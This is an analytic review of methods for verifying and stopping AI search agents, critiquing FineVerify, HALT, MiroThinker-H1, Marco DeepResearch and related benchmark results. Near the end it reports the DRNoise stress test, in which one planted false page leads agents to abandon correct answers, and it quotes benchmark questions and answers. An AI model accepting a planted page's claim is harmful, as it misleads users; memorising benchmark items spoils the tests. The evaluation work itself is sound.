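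The same small sample helps explain why missing evidence must not count in an answer's favour. Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of turning the marks into a score, and the table shows the accuracy with each on the two larger benchmarks.

| Scoring rule | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5-mini, DeepSearchQA | Gemini, BrowseComp-Plus | Gemini, DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not found" counts 0 | 60.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 90.0% |
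| "Not found" counts 0.5 | 61.0% | 76.5% | 67.0% | 90.0% |
| "Not found" counts 1 | 50.5% | 73.5% | 64.5% | 85.5% |
| Model reads the marks and gives a score | 60.5% | 75.0% | 66.5% | 89.5% |

Counting "not found" as 1 gives a perfect score to any answer that the search fails to contradict, and contradictions are rare. GPT-5-mini marked only 3 of the 60 conditions for its five wrong answers as contradicted. At least two of those answers therefore had no contradictions and would have ended the search with a perfect score. In the lighthouse example, a lighthouse with no web pages about it would beat Skerry Head.

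Runs that end without an answer make this worse. The verifier is prompted to mark every condition "not found" if the agent gave no concrete answer, so the lenient rule would give an empty answer a perfect score. With GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy under the lenient rule was within a point of a single run's, as expected of a system that nearly always accepts its first answer.

Giving unconfirmed conditions half credit, which ranks them above contradicted ones, changed the results by at most one question, probably because the verifiers marked few conditions as contradicted.

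Whichever rule is used, it depends on accurate marks and a faithful list of conditions. Reviewers checked small samples of both. They agreed with 96.6% of GPT-5-mini's marks and 95.9% of Gemini's, and judged 59 of 60 lists faithful to the question. The other list split "nominated twice for a writing award" into two separate nominations, each with its own check.

### Correcting the test with the method under test

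Zhao and colleagues also used the condition-by-condition marks to find mistakes in BrowseComp-Plus. They looked through their 200 questions for cases where the official answer failed a check or several different answers passed every check. Two of the researchers examined each case independently. They agreed on 10 errors and revised those questions or answers before computing the main results.

Four of the errors were in the questions. One question is about an article on the animated film *The Little Mermaid* by an author who supposedly won an architecture medal, but the medal went to someone else with the same name. When Chen and colleagues built the benchmark, they removed a question with the same kind of mix-up and 13 others that had ambiguous or multiple answers, but careful human review did not catch every error.

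The other six questions had more than one valid answer. For instance, a clue about an author of books on an addictive substance fits two books by Barbara Hodgson. In three cases, the added answers were only other names for the same person or place. One revision looks generous because the new answer key accepts "Sadiq", "Muhammad" and "M." as the first name of the geologist Muhammad Sadiq Malkani.

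These corrections probably made the benchmark more accurate, but they could also favour FineVerify. The added answers came from candidates that FineVerify had given perfect scores, so a valid answer that its verifier could not support would not have been added to the answer key this way. The advantage is likely to be small, because other methods also benefit when they pick one of the added answers. But with GPT-5-mini, FineVerify led both best-of-N and merging by only two of the 200 questions, and 10 revisions could easily produce a lead of that size.

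The 10 errors do not give the benchmark's overall error rate either, because the researchers examined only the questions that FineVerify flagged. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly, and according to the paper, the error rate of the whole set remains unmeasured.

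Other developers have also corrected the tests they report scores on. *Bathys* (2026), which describes a search agent, lists eight questions from the original BrowseComp whose official answers were misspelled, incomplete or not the only valid form. One asks for an actor who "went to a school" founded in the 1940s. The official answer is Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fits if an acting studio founded in 1949 counts as a school. The Bathys team counted the alternatives as correct in its own scores. Eight of 1,266 questions can change a score by at most 0.6 points, which is small but comparable to the gaps between leading models.

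To test whether the revisions had helped FineVerify, Zhao and colleagues drew another 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and left them uncorrected. The table compares GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the two sets.

| Method | Corrected set, 200 questions | Uncorrected set, 150 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 49.5% | 53.3% |
| Majority vote | 49.5% | 56.0% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 57.5% | 62.0% |
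| Best-of-N by stated confidence | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Merging the four answers | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| One overall verification score | 58.0% | 63.3% |
| FineVerify | 60.5% | 64.0% |

The gain over a single run was nearly the same, 10.7 points against 11.0, so the corrections did not create it. They may have affected FineVerify's lead over the other methods, however. On the uncorrected set, FineVerify beat the overall score by one question, compared with five on the corrected set, and beat best-of-N and merging by two. But the two sets contain different questions, so chance could explain the change. Scoring the original 200 questions against the old key would have been a more direct test, and it would have required no new runs for the six questions where only the key changed.

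## Continuing when an agent stops too early: HALT

FineVerify could choose only among answers that the agent had already found. HALT, which Roh and Han released in August 2026, acts earlier, when the agent decides to stop searching. It lists the facts that a question needs, compares each retrieved sentence with the list, and lets the agent stop only when the sentences cover every fact. On 511 questions where an agent had stopped too soon, continuing under this rule raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. But searching to the limit without the rule gave 31.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra searching.

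### The stopping rule

The agent in these tests splits a question into follow-up questions and runs one search for each, up to eight. Each search returns three sentences. HALT starts with a list of claims, one for each step of the question. After every search, a small verifier model compares the new sentences with each claim and gives one of three labels:

- Match means that the sentence supports the claim.
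- Partial means that the sentence comes from the right page but does not establish the fact.
- Null means that the sentence does neither.

HALT keeps the best label that each claim has received so far, and the agent stops once every claim has a match.

Take a question from Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*: "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" It needs two facts, and a run might go like this:

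| Search | Most useful sentence | Who directed the film | Director's country of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chris Columbus directed *Home Alone*. | Match | Null |
| 2 | Columbus studied film at New York University. | Match | Partial |
| 3 | Columbus was born in Spangler, Pennsylvania. | Match | Match |

After the second search, an agent might correctly guess from the university that Columbus is American, but the answer would still be premature. HALT sends the agent on to the third search. A laxer rule that stopped at the first match for any claim would have ended this run after one search, as it did on 77% of HotpotQA questions.

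The claims come from two sources. Gold claims are based on the benchmark's notes on which sentences answer the question. Real users don't have these notes, and claims based on them closely resemble the text the verifier should find. Generated claims come from a 3-billion-parameter (3B) model given only the question. In the example, that model can name Columbus only if it learned in training who directed the film. Otherwise, the verifier has to match "the director's country of birth" with a sentence that never mentions *Home Alone*, which may be why it matches generated claims less often.

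The verifier does respond to what the claims say. When Roh and Han gave it the claims from a different question, the share of questions it judged fully covered fell from 59% to 3% on 2WikiMultihopQA, another test that combines facts from several pages, but only from 68% to 20% on HotpotQA.

### How often agents stop too early

With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent nearly always chose when to stop. It stopped before covering all the gold claims on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, which often need longer chains of facts. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B instead ran until its search budget was used up on 78% to 88% of questions. Its runs averaged fewer than six searches, so some of those that used up the budget must have hit a limit other than the eight-search maximum.

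The figures for the 7B agent probably overstate how often an extra search would have helped. In some of those runs, the agent may already have had the evidence but the verifier missed it, and in others, another search would not have found it. When Roh and Han made the agent continue, it reached full coverage on 290 more questions from HotpotQA (29% of all questions), 311 more from 2WikiMultihopQA (31%) and 135 more from MuSiQue (15%). These percentages are a better estimate of how often the agent stopped before finding evidence it could have found.

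Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a different method and also found that small agents often answer too early. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, they had GPT-4.1-mini label the evidence in 28,493 runs. Qwen2.5-7B answered without clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of its runs. Agents trained to search through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, did so in 35.3%. These trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with sufficient evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it. They were also more likely to have sufficient evidence but not answer, which happened in 8.5% of their runs compared with 3.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

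Larger models can stop early too. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 searches and 100 page visits per BrowseComp question. The model used about 14 searches and one page visit on average, and scored 12.6%. Showing it the remaining budget after each call raised the score to 14.6%. It still scored 12.8% when it was shown its budget but had a limit of 10 instead of 100, so part of the benefit came from using each search better.

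*SearchAtlas* (2026) also estimates coverage, but from an agent's queries alone, by measuring the share of a question's conditions that appear in the queries that led to the answer. This is a weaker test than HALT's because an agent can search for a condition without finding out whether its answer meets that condition.

### Making the agent continue

Roh and Han reran the 7B agent on the questions it had left uncovered. If the agent tried to stop before every claim had a match, the program made it search again, up to a limit of eight searches. They scored answers by exact match, which requires the same words as the reference answer but ignores details such as capital letters.

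A separate 3B model wrote every answer from the retrieved sentences. This keeps differences in answer writing out of the comparison, but the 16.2% is therefore not the agent's own accuracy. The agent might have filled some gaps correctly from memory.

The table shows results when only the uncovered questions continued and the rest kept their original stopping point. Gains are in percentage points over all questions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

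| Dataset | Questions continued | Gain, gold claims | Gain, generated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 511 | 8.2 (6.2 to 10.3) | 7.1 (5.1 to 9.2) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 635 | 2.7 (0.8 to 4.5) | 2.8 (0.9 to 4.6) |
| MuSiQue | 723 | 4.3 (2.7 to 5.9) | 3.6 (2.2 to 5.2) |

All six intervals lie above zero, so the extra searching clearly helped. On the 511 HotpotQA questions, the number of right answers rose from 83 to 165 when the agent stopped at coverage. Searching to the limit produced 159, a gain of 76 rather than 82, and the difference of six could easily be chance. The clearer advantage of stopping at coverage is that it saved searches.

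HALT also selected which questions to continue, and this may matter more than when it ended the search. Continuing on every question, as Zeng and colleagues did, risks replacing right answers with wrong ones. But Roh and Han did not report a run that continued all questions or a random subset of them, so it is unknown how much HALT's selection helped.

Their claim that the gain does not depend on gold claims is also less secure than it looks from the table. The generated-claim runs continued exactly as many questions as the gold-claim runs in all three datasets, so they apparently picked the questions with gold claims both times and used generated claims only to decide when to end each forced search. A system without the benchmark's notes would have to pick the questions with generated claims too, and would probably continue many that already had enough evidence.

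### Whether coverage explains the gain

Roh and Han argue that the gain came from completing the evidence rather than from extra searching in general. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 26.2 points on the 290 questions that reached full coverage and by 2.7 points on the other 221. The corresponding gains were 7.7 and 0.9 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, and 15.6 and 3.1 on MuSiQue.

This is good evidence that finding the missing sentence helps, but weak evidence for the stopping rule, because the runs were grouped by what happened after the agent continued. If every run had searched to the limit and the verifier had only labelled the runs afterwards, the runs that found the missing sentence would still have improved more than the others. Those runs may also have had easier questions, with evidence that a plain query could find and a small model could read.

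The problem is clearer in the generated-claim results on MuSiQue, where only 14 of the 723 continued questions reached coverage. The gain of 3.6 points is about 33 right answers, so even if all 14 had changed from wrong to right, more than half of the gain would have come from questions that never passed the coverage test. A fairer experiment would give a control group the same number of searches but end them at points unrelated to the evidence.

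*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system with evidence-based stopping, a Salesforce system that writes sales reports on companies. Each of its agents lists the information it must find before it may finish. Without those lists, the average score for how fully a report answered 124 checklist questions fell from 4.31 to 4.02 out of 5. Calls to public search fell from 327 to 224, and calls to internal company data fell from 90 to 64. The lists therefore made the agents search more, but this experiment also does not show whether the same number of extra calls without lists would have raised the score as much.

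S2G-RAG has a judge that checks whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, identifies the missing fact for the next query. Removing the judge lowered exact match on HotpotQA from 43.3% to 27.5%, but this removed both the stopping decision and the better queries. The judge accepted incomplete evidence in only 6.4% of cases, but in 31.6% it continued the search although the agent already had every necessary page. Accuracy also levelled off as the number of allowed searches grew, so many of the later searches probably added little.

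### Searching after the evidence is complete

With gold claims, HALT reduced searches more for the 3B agent than for the 7B agent. It cut the 3B agent's searches by 45% on HotpotQA, 37% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 20% on MuSiQue. With generated claims, those reductions were 18%, 17% and 2%. The 7B agent already stopped early by itself, and HALT cut its searches by only 6% to 9% even with gold claims.

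Five of the six tests on the 3B agent ruled out an accuracy loss of more than 2 points. The exception, described earlier, was HotpotQA with gold claims. The 2-point margin is loose for MuSiQue, because the agent scored only about 8% and a loss of that size would be about a quarter of its right answers.

A fixed limit does nearly as well as HALT with generated claims. The table gives the 3B agent's exact-match accuracy and its average number of searches.

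| Stopping rule | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's full run | 18.2%, 5.5 searches | 30.6%, 5.7 searches | 7.6%, 5.5 searches |
| HALT, generated claims | 18.5%, 4.6 searches | 30.5%, 4.7 searches | 7.5%, 5.4 searches |
| Always stop after five | 18.7%, 5 searches | 30.9%, 5 searches | 7.6%, 5 searches |
| Always stop after three | 18.4%, 3 searches | 29.4%, 3 searches | 6.6%, 3 searches |

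On 2WikiMultihopQA, stopping after three searches gave nearly the same accuracy as HALT with a third fewer searches. HALT avoids having to choose a search limit for each dataset in advance, but this advantage is small in these results.

The savings also depend on how researchers count them. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47.4 seconds to 40.6 with generated claims and 30.9 with gold ones. But by Roh and Han's count, HALT processed 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than it saved. They counted everything the verifier read, but counted as saved only the text the agent would have written, so the figure overstates the extra processing.

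Extra searches can also make an agent less willing to abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. For o4-mini, accuracy peaked at about seven searches, while abstention worsened as the limit rose. They measured cost as

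cost per correct response = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

where g is the number of tokens the model writes for a question, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. Search doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765.

A coverage rule makes this problem worse unless it comes with a rule for giving up. An unanswerable question never reaches full coverage, so HALT would let the agent search until it reaches the limit and then answer anyway.

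Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested a rule for when agents should stop searching. They made a search tool return irrelevant text and asked agents to judge each result. The agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions on its own. When the program forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. Stating the rule in the prompt worked only partly, so the program had to enforce it by removing every option except answering. Because the search results were irrelevant, many of the right answers must have come from memory, without a supporting source.

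*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a search as unnecessary if the model gives the same answer to the query without it. Its training method cut such searches from more than 27% of the total in earlier systems to 2.3%. A search that confirms what the model already believes would count as unnecessary by this measure, even if it supplies a source the user wants for a claim.

### From closed pools to open Wikipedia

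In the main HALT experiments, the agent searched a small pool of paragraphs for each question, and the pool always contained the necessary evidence. On HotpotQA the pool has ten paragraphs, and eight searches can return up to 24 sentences from it, so even a poorly targeted search has a fair chance of finding the missing fact. Continuing to search is likely to help less on the web.

Roh and Han also tried HALT with the 3B agent on about 7.9 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on 1,000 HotpotQA questions fell from 30.6% to 10.9%, mainly because the agent found worse evidence. HALT detected full coverage on 6.4% of questions, down from 67.6% in the closed pool, and saved only 4% of searches. In a smaller test with generated claims, it stopped the agent on 3 of 125 questions.

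The agent was right on 39.1% of the 64 HotpotQA questions where HALT stopped it, and on 9.2% of the rest. Roh and Han suggest that coverage could identify the questions an agent can answer. This would be a very strict rule for abstaining, since answering only those 64 questions would keep 25 right answers and discard about 86. The test also used gold claims, which a working system would not have.

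They did not report forced continuation on open Wikipedia. If the verifier recognised coverage just as rarely there, nearly every question would run to the search limit, and HALT would amount to a longer search with an extra model. They also did not test search agents above 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may stop differently. In Zhang and colleagues' broken-tool tests, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

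## Agents built around verification: MiroThinker-H1 and Marco DeepResearch

HALT and the verifiers before it were added to existing agents, while two systems from March 2026 include checking in the agent's design. MiroThinker-H1, from the Singapore company MiroMind, checks its steps during the search as well as its final answer. Marco DeepResearch, from Alibaba's international commerce division, also applies checks to its training data. Both systems score far higher than their single-pass baselines, but checking was rarely the only difference.

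### Two verifiers in MiroThinker-H1

H1 adds a local and a global verifier to MiroThinker-1.7, an agent that MiroMind trained for long searches. The company describes both in its technical report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026).

The local verifier works during the search. A ReAct-style agent tends to take the step its model rates most probable, so it can spend a long run confirming its first guess. The local verifier prompts it to explore other steps and gather feedback on them. In the West Bengal example, an agent that has found the article on fermented foods might keep looking up the article's three authors. A local check could prompt it to look for other publications instead.

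The global verifier checks the whole chain of evidence behind an answer. If the evidence has gaps, the agent must fill them or try again. Within a set compute budget, the system then picks the answer with the most complete and reliable evidence.

MiroMind does not report the verifiers' prompts or their rates of false acceptance and false rejection, so it is hard to tell whether the verifiers judge answers well or mainly make the agent search differently.

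### The test on 295 hard questions

To test the local verifier by itself, the MiroMind team selected 295 BrowseComp questions on which MiroThinker-1.7 "frequently fails".

| Agent | Accuracy | Average steps, including retries |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 32.1% | 1,185.2 |
| With the local verifier only | 58.5% | 210.8 |

The gain is about 78 questions, far more than sampling error would produce. Restarts alone cannot explain it either, because the baseline agent could also restart. On BrowseComp, an agent that reached the 300-step limit without a valid answer restarted with only the question, up to five times.

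That rule helps explain the fall in steps. The baseline agent averaged 1,185 steps, so it typically went through about four attempts or more, while the average with the verifier fits within one attempt. The verifier may therefore have helped mostly by getting the agent to an answer before the limit, rather than by catching wrong answers.

In its *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* announcement, MiroMind interprets the fall in steps as a sign that the verifier filters out steps that yield no new information. That is plausible, but MiroMind doesn't say whether it counts the verifier's own work as steps. Training can also shorten runs without a verifier. A smaller version of MiroThinker-1.7 took about 43% fewer rounds than its same-size predecessor and scored higher.

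### Why failed questions look easier the second time

The choice of questions is a more serious problem. MiroMind does not say how many runs it used to decide that the agent "frequently fails" a question, or whether it reran the baseline after choosing the 295 questions. If the 32.1% comes from the same runs it used to choose them, that figure is too low.

Suppose an agent faces 600 questions that it solves 90% of the time and 400 that it solves 20% of the time. A researcher collects the questions it fails and runs the same agent on them again without changing anything.

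| Questions | Chance of a right answer | Failed in the first run | Of those, right in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| 400 hard | 20% | 320 | 64 |
| All 1,000 | 62% on average | 380 | 118 (31%) |

On the second run, the unchanged agent goes from 0% to 31% on the questions it failed. If the researcher had added a verifier before that run, the verifier would seem to have fixed 118 answers. But on average the agent also gets 118 of the 620 questions it first answered correctly wrong the second time, so its accuracy on all 1,000 questions is still 62%.

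This is regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, people in medicine easily mistake it for the effect of a programme when they have no equivalent comparison group. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports the pattern in comparisons of language models. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where it started low and mostly fell where it started high, although regression did not explain why some subjects improved and others declined.

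Choosing questions based on several runs reduces the false gain but does not remove it. Suppose the researcher in the example runs the agent three times and keeps the questions it fails at least twice. The agent scores 15% on those questions in the three selection runs and 23% in a new run, an 8-point gain without any change to the agent.

The remedy is to choose the questions with one set of runs and measure the baseline with another. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains*, a study of models that train on their own answers. They used eight attempts at each of 10,999 maths problems to choose 1,163 of medium difficulty, then measured the baseline with 128 new attempts at each of those. The average solve rate was 52.2% in the selection runs and 55.2% in the new ones.

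They also measured how much an unchanged model can seem to improve. Qwen3-8B failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems. In another 128 attempts at each, it solved seven of them once each. A common measure of new ability would count all seven as problems the model had learned to solve.

MiroThinker's 32.1% baseline suggests that MiroMind ran the agent again after choosing the questions. If the agent had failed all of these questions in one run, its score for that run would be 0%. If it had failed each of them in at least two of three runs, its average over those runs could be at most 33.3%, and only if it had solved every question exactly once. A baseline as high as 32.1% is easier to explain with a new run, though a looser rule for choosing questions could also produce it.

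Regression to the mean is also unlikely to explain the whole gain. MiroThinker-1.7 would have to solve 58.5% of these questions without help, which seems inconsistent with a set that it "frequently fails". Regression could still account for some of the 26.4 points, and rerunning the baseline on the same 295 questions would show how many.

### Gains on the full benchmark

MiroThinker-1.7 scored 74.0% on the full BrowseComp benchmark, and H1 scored 88.2%. Regression to the mean cannot explain this 14.2-point gain, because the scores cover all the questions, not a subset selected for being hard.

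However, it does not show which verifier helped. MiroMind compares the local verifier's result with the 14.2-point gain and then credits the same gain to the global verifier, which it never tested alone. The 78 extra correct answers on the hard subset would add 6.2 points to the full score if the local verifier changed nothing elsewhere. The rest of the 14.2 points could come from the global verifier, from the local verifier's effect on the other 971 questions, or from extra computation.

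H1 normally runs with 16 times a base amount of compute, and at that budget it scored 85.9% on BrowseComp. Reaching 88.2% took 64 times the base amount. The low step count in the local test is therefore little indication of how much compute the full system uses.

MiroMind does not give MiroThinker-1.7 the same amount of compute as MiroThinker-H1, for instance by running it 16 times and taking a majority vote or the most confident answer. The 14.2-point gain therefore includes the effect of the extra compute. MiroThinker-H1 scored higher on all eleven search, science and finance benchmarks that MiroMind reports, by between 2.3 and 14.2 points. On 50 long research reports, its factual accuracy score was only slightly higher, at 79.1 compared with 78.5.

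### Verification in Marco's training data

In *Marco DeepResearch*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller agent of the same name from Qwen3-8B. They added checks to the training questions, the example trajectories and the way the finished agent answers.

Makers of hard search questions often replace names with vague descriptions, which can leave a question with several valid answers. For many of its questions, the Marco DeepResearch team started from the answer and had a model write two or three clues to it. A second model then searched for other answers that fit all the clues. If it found one, a third model added a clue and the second model searched again, for up to ten rounds. The team read 100 finished questions, including some made by a different method, and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than 10%.

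To make the trajectories, the team had a main agent split each problem into parts, a second agent search for each part, and a verifier run its own searches to check the partial results and the final answer. When a check failed, the agents revised and repeated that step. The team then rewrote each trajectory as the work of a single agent, so that Marco would learn to search, check and correct by itself. They also took runs with wrong answers, had a verifier diagnose them, and kept the reruns that reached the right answer.

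StepFun, another Chinese company, similarly trained its 32-billion-parameter agent on examples of corrected errors. In the method described in its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a strong model attempts a question. If its answer doesn't match the answer key, it reflects and tries again, up to three times. StepFun keeps the runs that end correctly and deletes phrases such as "according to user hints" so that the correction looks spontaneous.

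StepFun adds runs that are right the first time to its training set without any reflection. This part of the data therefore has many examples of a model doubting a wrong answer and changing it, but none of it doubting a right answer and keeping it. A model trained on this data could learn to change its answer whenever it reflects. StepFun's separate fact-checking examples, with verdicts of "support", "refute" or "doubtful", may offset that.

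### Separating the verifier from the fresh start

When Marco answers a question, it combines its verifier with Discard-all, which restarts runs that go badly, for example by reaching their step limit. The program deletes everything except the question and the standing instructions, and the agent starts again. Each proposed answer is checked against fixed rules and by Marco itself. The agent can then propose other answers until it has made 600 tool calls in total. At the end, Marco compares all the proposed answers and gives a final one.

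Zhu and colleagues tested the parts one at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding each part. The BrowseComp column uses a random sample of 200 questions.

| Part added | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA, text only | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that training questions have one answer | −0.4 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Trajectories with verification | +0.7 | +0.2 | +5.2 | +2.0 |
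| Discard-all | +6.4 | +9.6 | +0.3 | −3.0 |
| Verifier, on top of Discard-all | +8.6 | +8.2 | +8.4 | +10.0 |

(The paper prints the first GAIA gain as 1.7, but the two scores, 55.3% and 57.6%, differ by 2.3.)

The training checks had little measurable effect. On the BrowseComp sample, the changes of −0.4 and +0.7 amount to about one question each. Each change also comes from comparing two separately trained models, which would differ somewhat even with identical data. When Xu and colleagues trained the same model by the same method with different random seeds, the ratio of problems lost to problems gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53.

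The 5.2-point gain on GAIA is larger, but it could have causes other than the checks. The team compared training on ordinary trajectories with training on ordinary trajectories plus verified ones, and does not say that the total amount of data stayed the same. The added examples also came from several agents working together. Better planning or more data could have helped as much as the checks did.

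Discard-all accounted for 43% of the two answering methods' combined gain on the BrowseComp sample and 54% on BrowseComp-ZH. It had almost no effect on GAIA, and the score on xbench-DeepSearch fell by about three questions. These last two benchmarks usually require shorter searches, so the agent probably had less need to start again.

Other developers have found similar or larger benefits from clearing an agent's memory, without adding a verifier. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced Discard-all, which clears the memory once a run fills 80% of the text the model can take in. With it, DeepSeek's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 51.4% to 67.6%. The medical search agent in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) gained 10.6 points on BrowseComp and 9.6 on its Chinese counterpart. A paper that introduced clearing and checking together and credited the whole gain to checking would therefore exaggerate the effect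 of checking, perhaps severely.

StepFun suggests in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that Discard-all works like repeated attempts, because the agent must reason from scratch until it finds a path it has verified itself. If so, the agent does some self-checking even in the row without a verifier.

The row for the verifier is the strongest evidence in the paper. The gains are similar on all four benchmarks and total roughly 60 questions out of 690. That is more than three standard errors, even without pairing the answers by question, which would make the estimate more precise. The trained model also stayed the same, so differences in training cannot explain the gain.

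The row measures the combined effect of the verifier and the extra searching it allows. Both versions may have had the same limit of 600 calls, but an agent that stops at its first answer uses fewer calls than one that keeps looking for more candidates. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many calls each version made. They also do not include a version that collects the same candidates and picks the one with the highest confidence, a rule that achieved most of FineVerify's gain with GPT-5-mini.

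Marco's lead over other small agents also depends on the answering methods. Its full system scored 31.4% on BrowseComp, while an earlier MiroThinker with 8 billion parameters scored 31.1%. Without Discard-all and the verifier, Marco scored 17.3% on the sample.

### The same separation without new training

In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without retraining it. They used BrowseComp and their own benchmark of 544 harder questions. They generated those questions automatically from a map of links between Wikipedia pages, using clues that each fit many candidates.

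Their verifier reads the question and the agent's latest reasoning and judges whether the answer meets every condition before the agent commits to it. The researchers added it to Discard-all and to a milder method that replaces a long memory with a summary.

| Method | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 58.8% | 10.0% |
| Summary | 63.9% | 11.3% |
| Summary and verifier | 67.8% | 15.4% |
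| Discard-all | 67.1% | 12.4% |
| Discard-all and verifier | 72.9% | 16.8% |

The verifier added 3.9 to 5.8 points in all four comparisons. It contributed more than Discard-all on LoHoSearch (4.4 points against 2.4) but less on BrowseComp. Restarting gives the agent another chance to find the answer, but on LoHoSearch many wrong candidates meet some of the conditions, so checking every condition may matter more.

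These gains are smaller than Marco's, but the models, verifiers and budgets all differ, so the gap does not measure the value of Marco's training. A cleaner test would compare versions of Marco trained with and without the verified data, using the same verifier for both.

LoHoSearch also reports a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran 16 times per question and the answer with the highest stated confidence was used. This scored 24.6%, compared with 16.8% for Discard-all with the verifier. At least one of the 16 runs was right on 38.3% of questions. Sixteen runs probably use much more compute than one run with restarts and checks, but the paper does not report compute for either.

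## When the right evidence is found and the wrong answer stands

Sending an agent back to search helps only if it has not yet found the page it needs. Sometimes the agent already has the page and still answers incorrectly. To measure how often this happens, Liu, Mao and colleagues (*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, 2026) ran six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. They divided the failures by whether the agent had retrieved at least one document from which it could derive the answer.

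Five of the agents lacked such a document in 52–64% of their failures, while Kimi K2.6 had one in 52% of its failures. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved such a document and others did not. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Agents therefore almost always needed such a document to answer correctly, but those that retrieved one still answered wrongly about a quarter of the time.

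Liu, Mao and colleagues recorded which documents the agent retrieved, while Liang and colleagues looked for the decision that caused the failure. This difference could explain the apparent conflict with SearchAuditor, where only 22.8% of failures were mainly due to a gap in the search. In one case, the correct answer was Idaho's state bird, the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, made every other clue fit and answered "Himalayan monal". If it never retrieved a page on Idaho's bird, the first method would record missing evidence and the second a badly chosen candidate.

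Some failures that occurred after an agent had found the right evidence were not reasoning errors. Some runs ended without an answer, and about a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers were close in wording to the correct one. Finding evidence is still the larger problem on the live web, where four agents lacked sufficient evidence in 68–88% of their errors, as judged by a language model.

### One false page among the records

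*DRNoise* (2026) describes a test in which the right evidence is always available. Each of its 100 tasks has two chains of records. Either chain leads to the answer, but no single record contains it. The records, about 16 per task, are mixed in with the BrowseComp-Plus documents. The researchers ran each agent on this collection, then again after adding one page that states a wrong answer outright.

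One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent could work this out from the first chain:

1. A vendor directory shows that code V-73 belongs to Brindle Components and V-18 to Orison Fabrication.
2. Certification records give the expiry date for each code.
3. Shipment records give the scheduled and actual arrival times.

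Only Brindle meets both conditions. The second chain also leads to Brindle, through payment accounts and a record of punctuality at the gate. The added page is a short trade-magazine review that names Orison as the supplier that met both conditions.

To confirm Brindle, an agent must check its certificate and every March shipment, then rule out the other suppliers. One late shipment or an expired certificate is enough to disprove Orison, so an agent that doubted the review could reject it with much less work than finding the right answer would take.

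The table gives averages over three runs. The last column covers only the tasks that the model had solved without the false page.

| Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
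| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The first four models lost 66 to 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but it had few right answers to begin with. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a different system called MiroFlow, so the effect does not depend on one agent design. With keyword search instead of search by meaning, GPT-5.4 solved 23 tasks without the false page and none with it.

### Fewer searches and unused records

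In one pair of GPT-5.4 runs, the agent solved 81 tasks without the false page and 12 with it. With the page, 87 of its answers matched the page's false claim, its average number of searches per task fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it retrieved a complete chain of records on 16 tasks instead of 45.

GPT-5.4 answered early even without the false page. It solved 81 tasks but had a complete chain on only 45, so at least 36 of its right answers came without one. In some of these, it may have combined records from both chains. In others, it probably guessed correctly from partial evidence, which is much easier when no page contains a competing answer.

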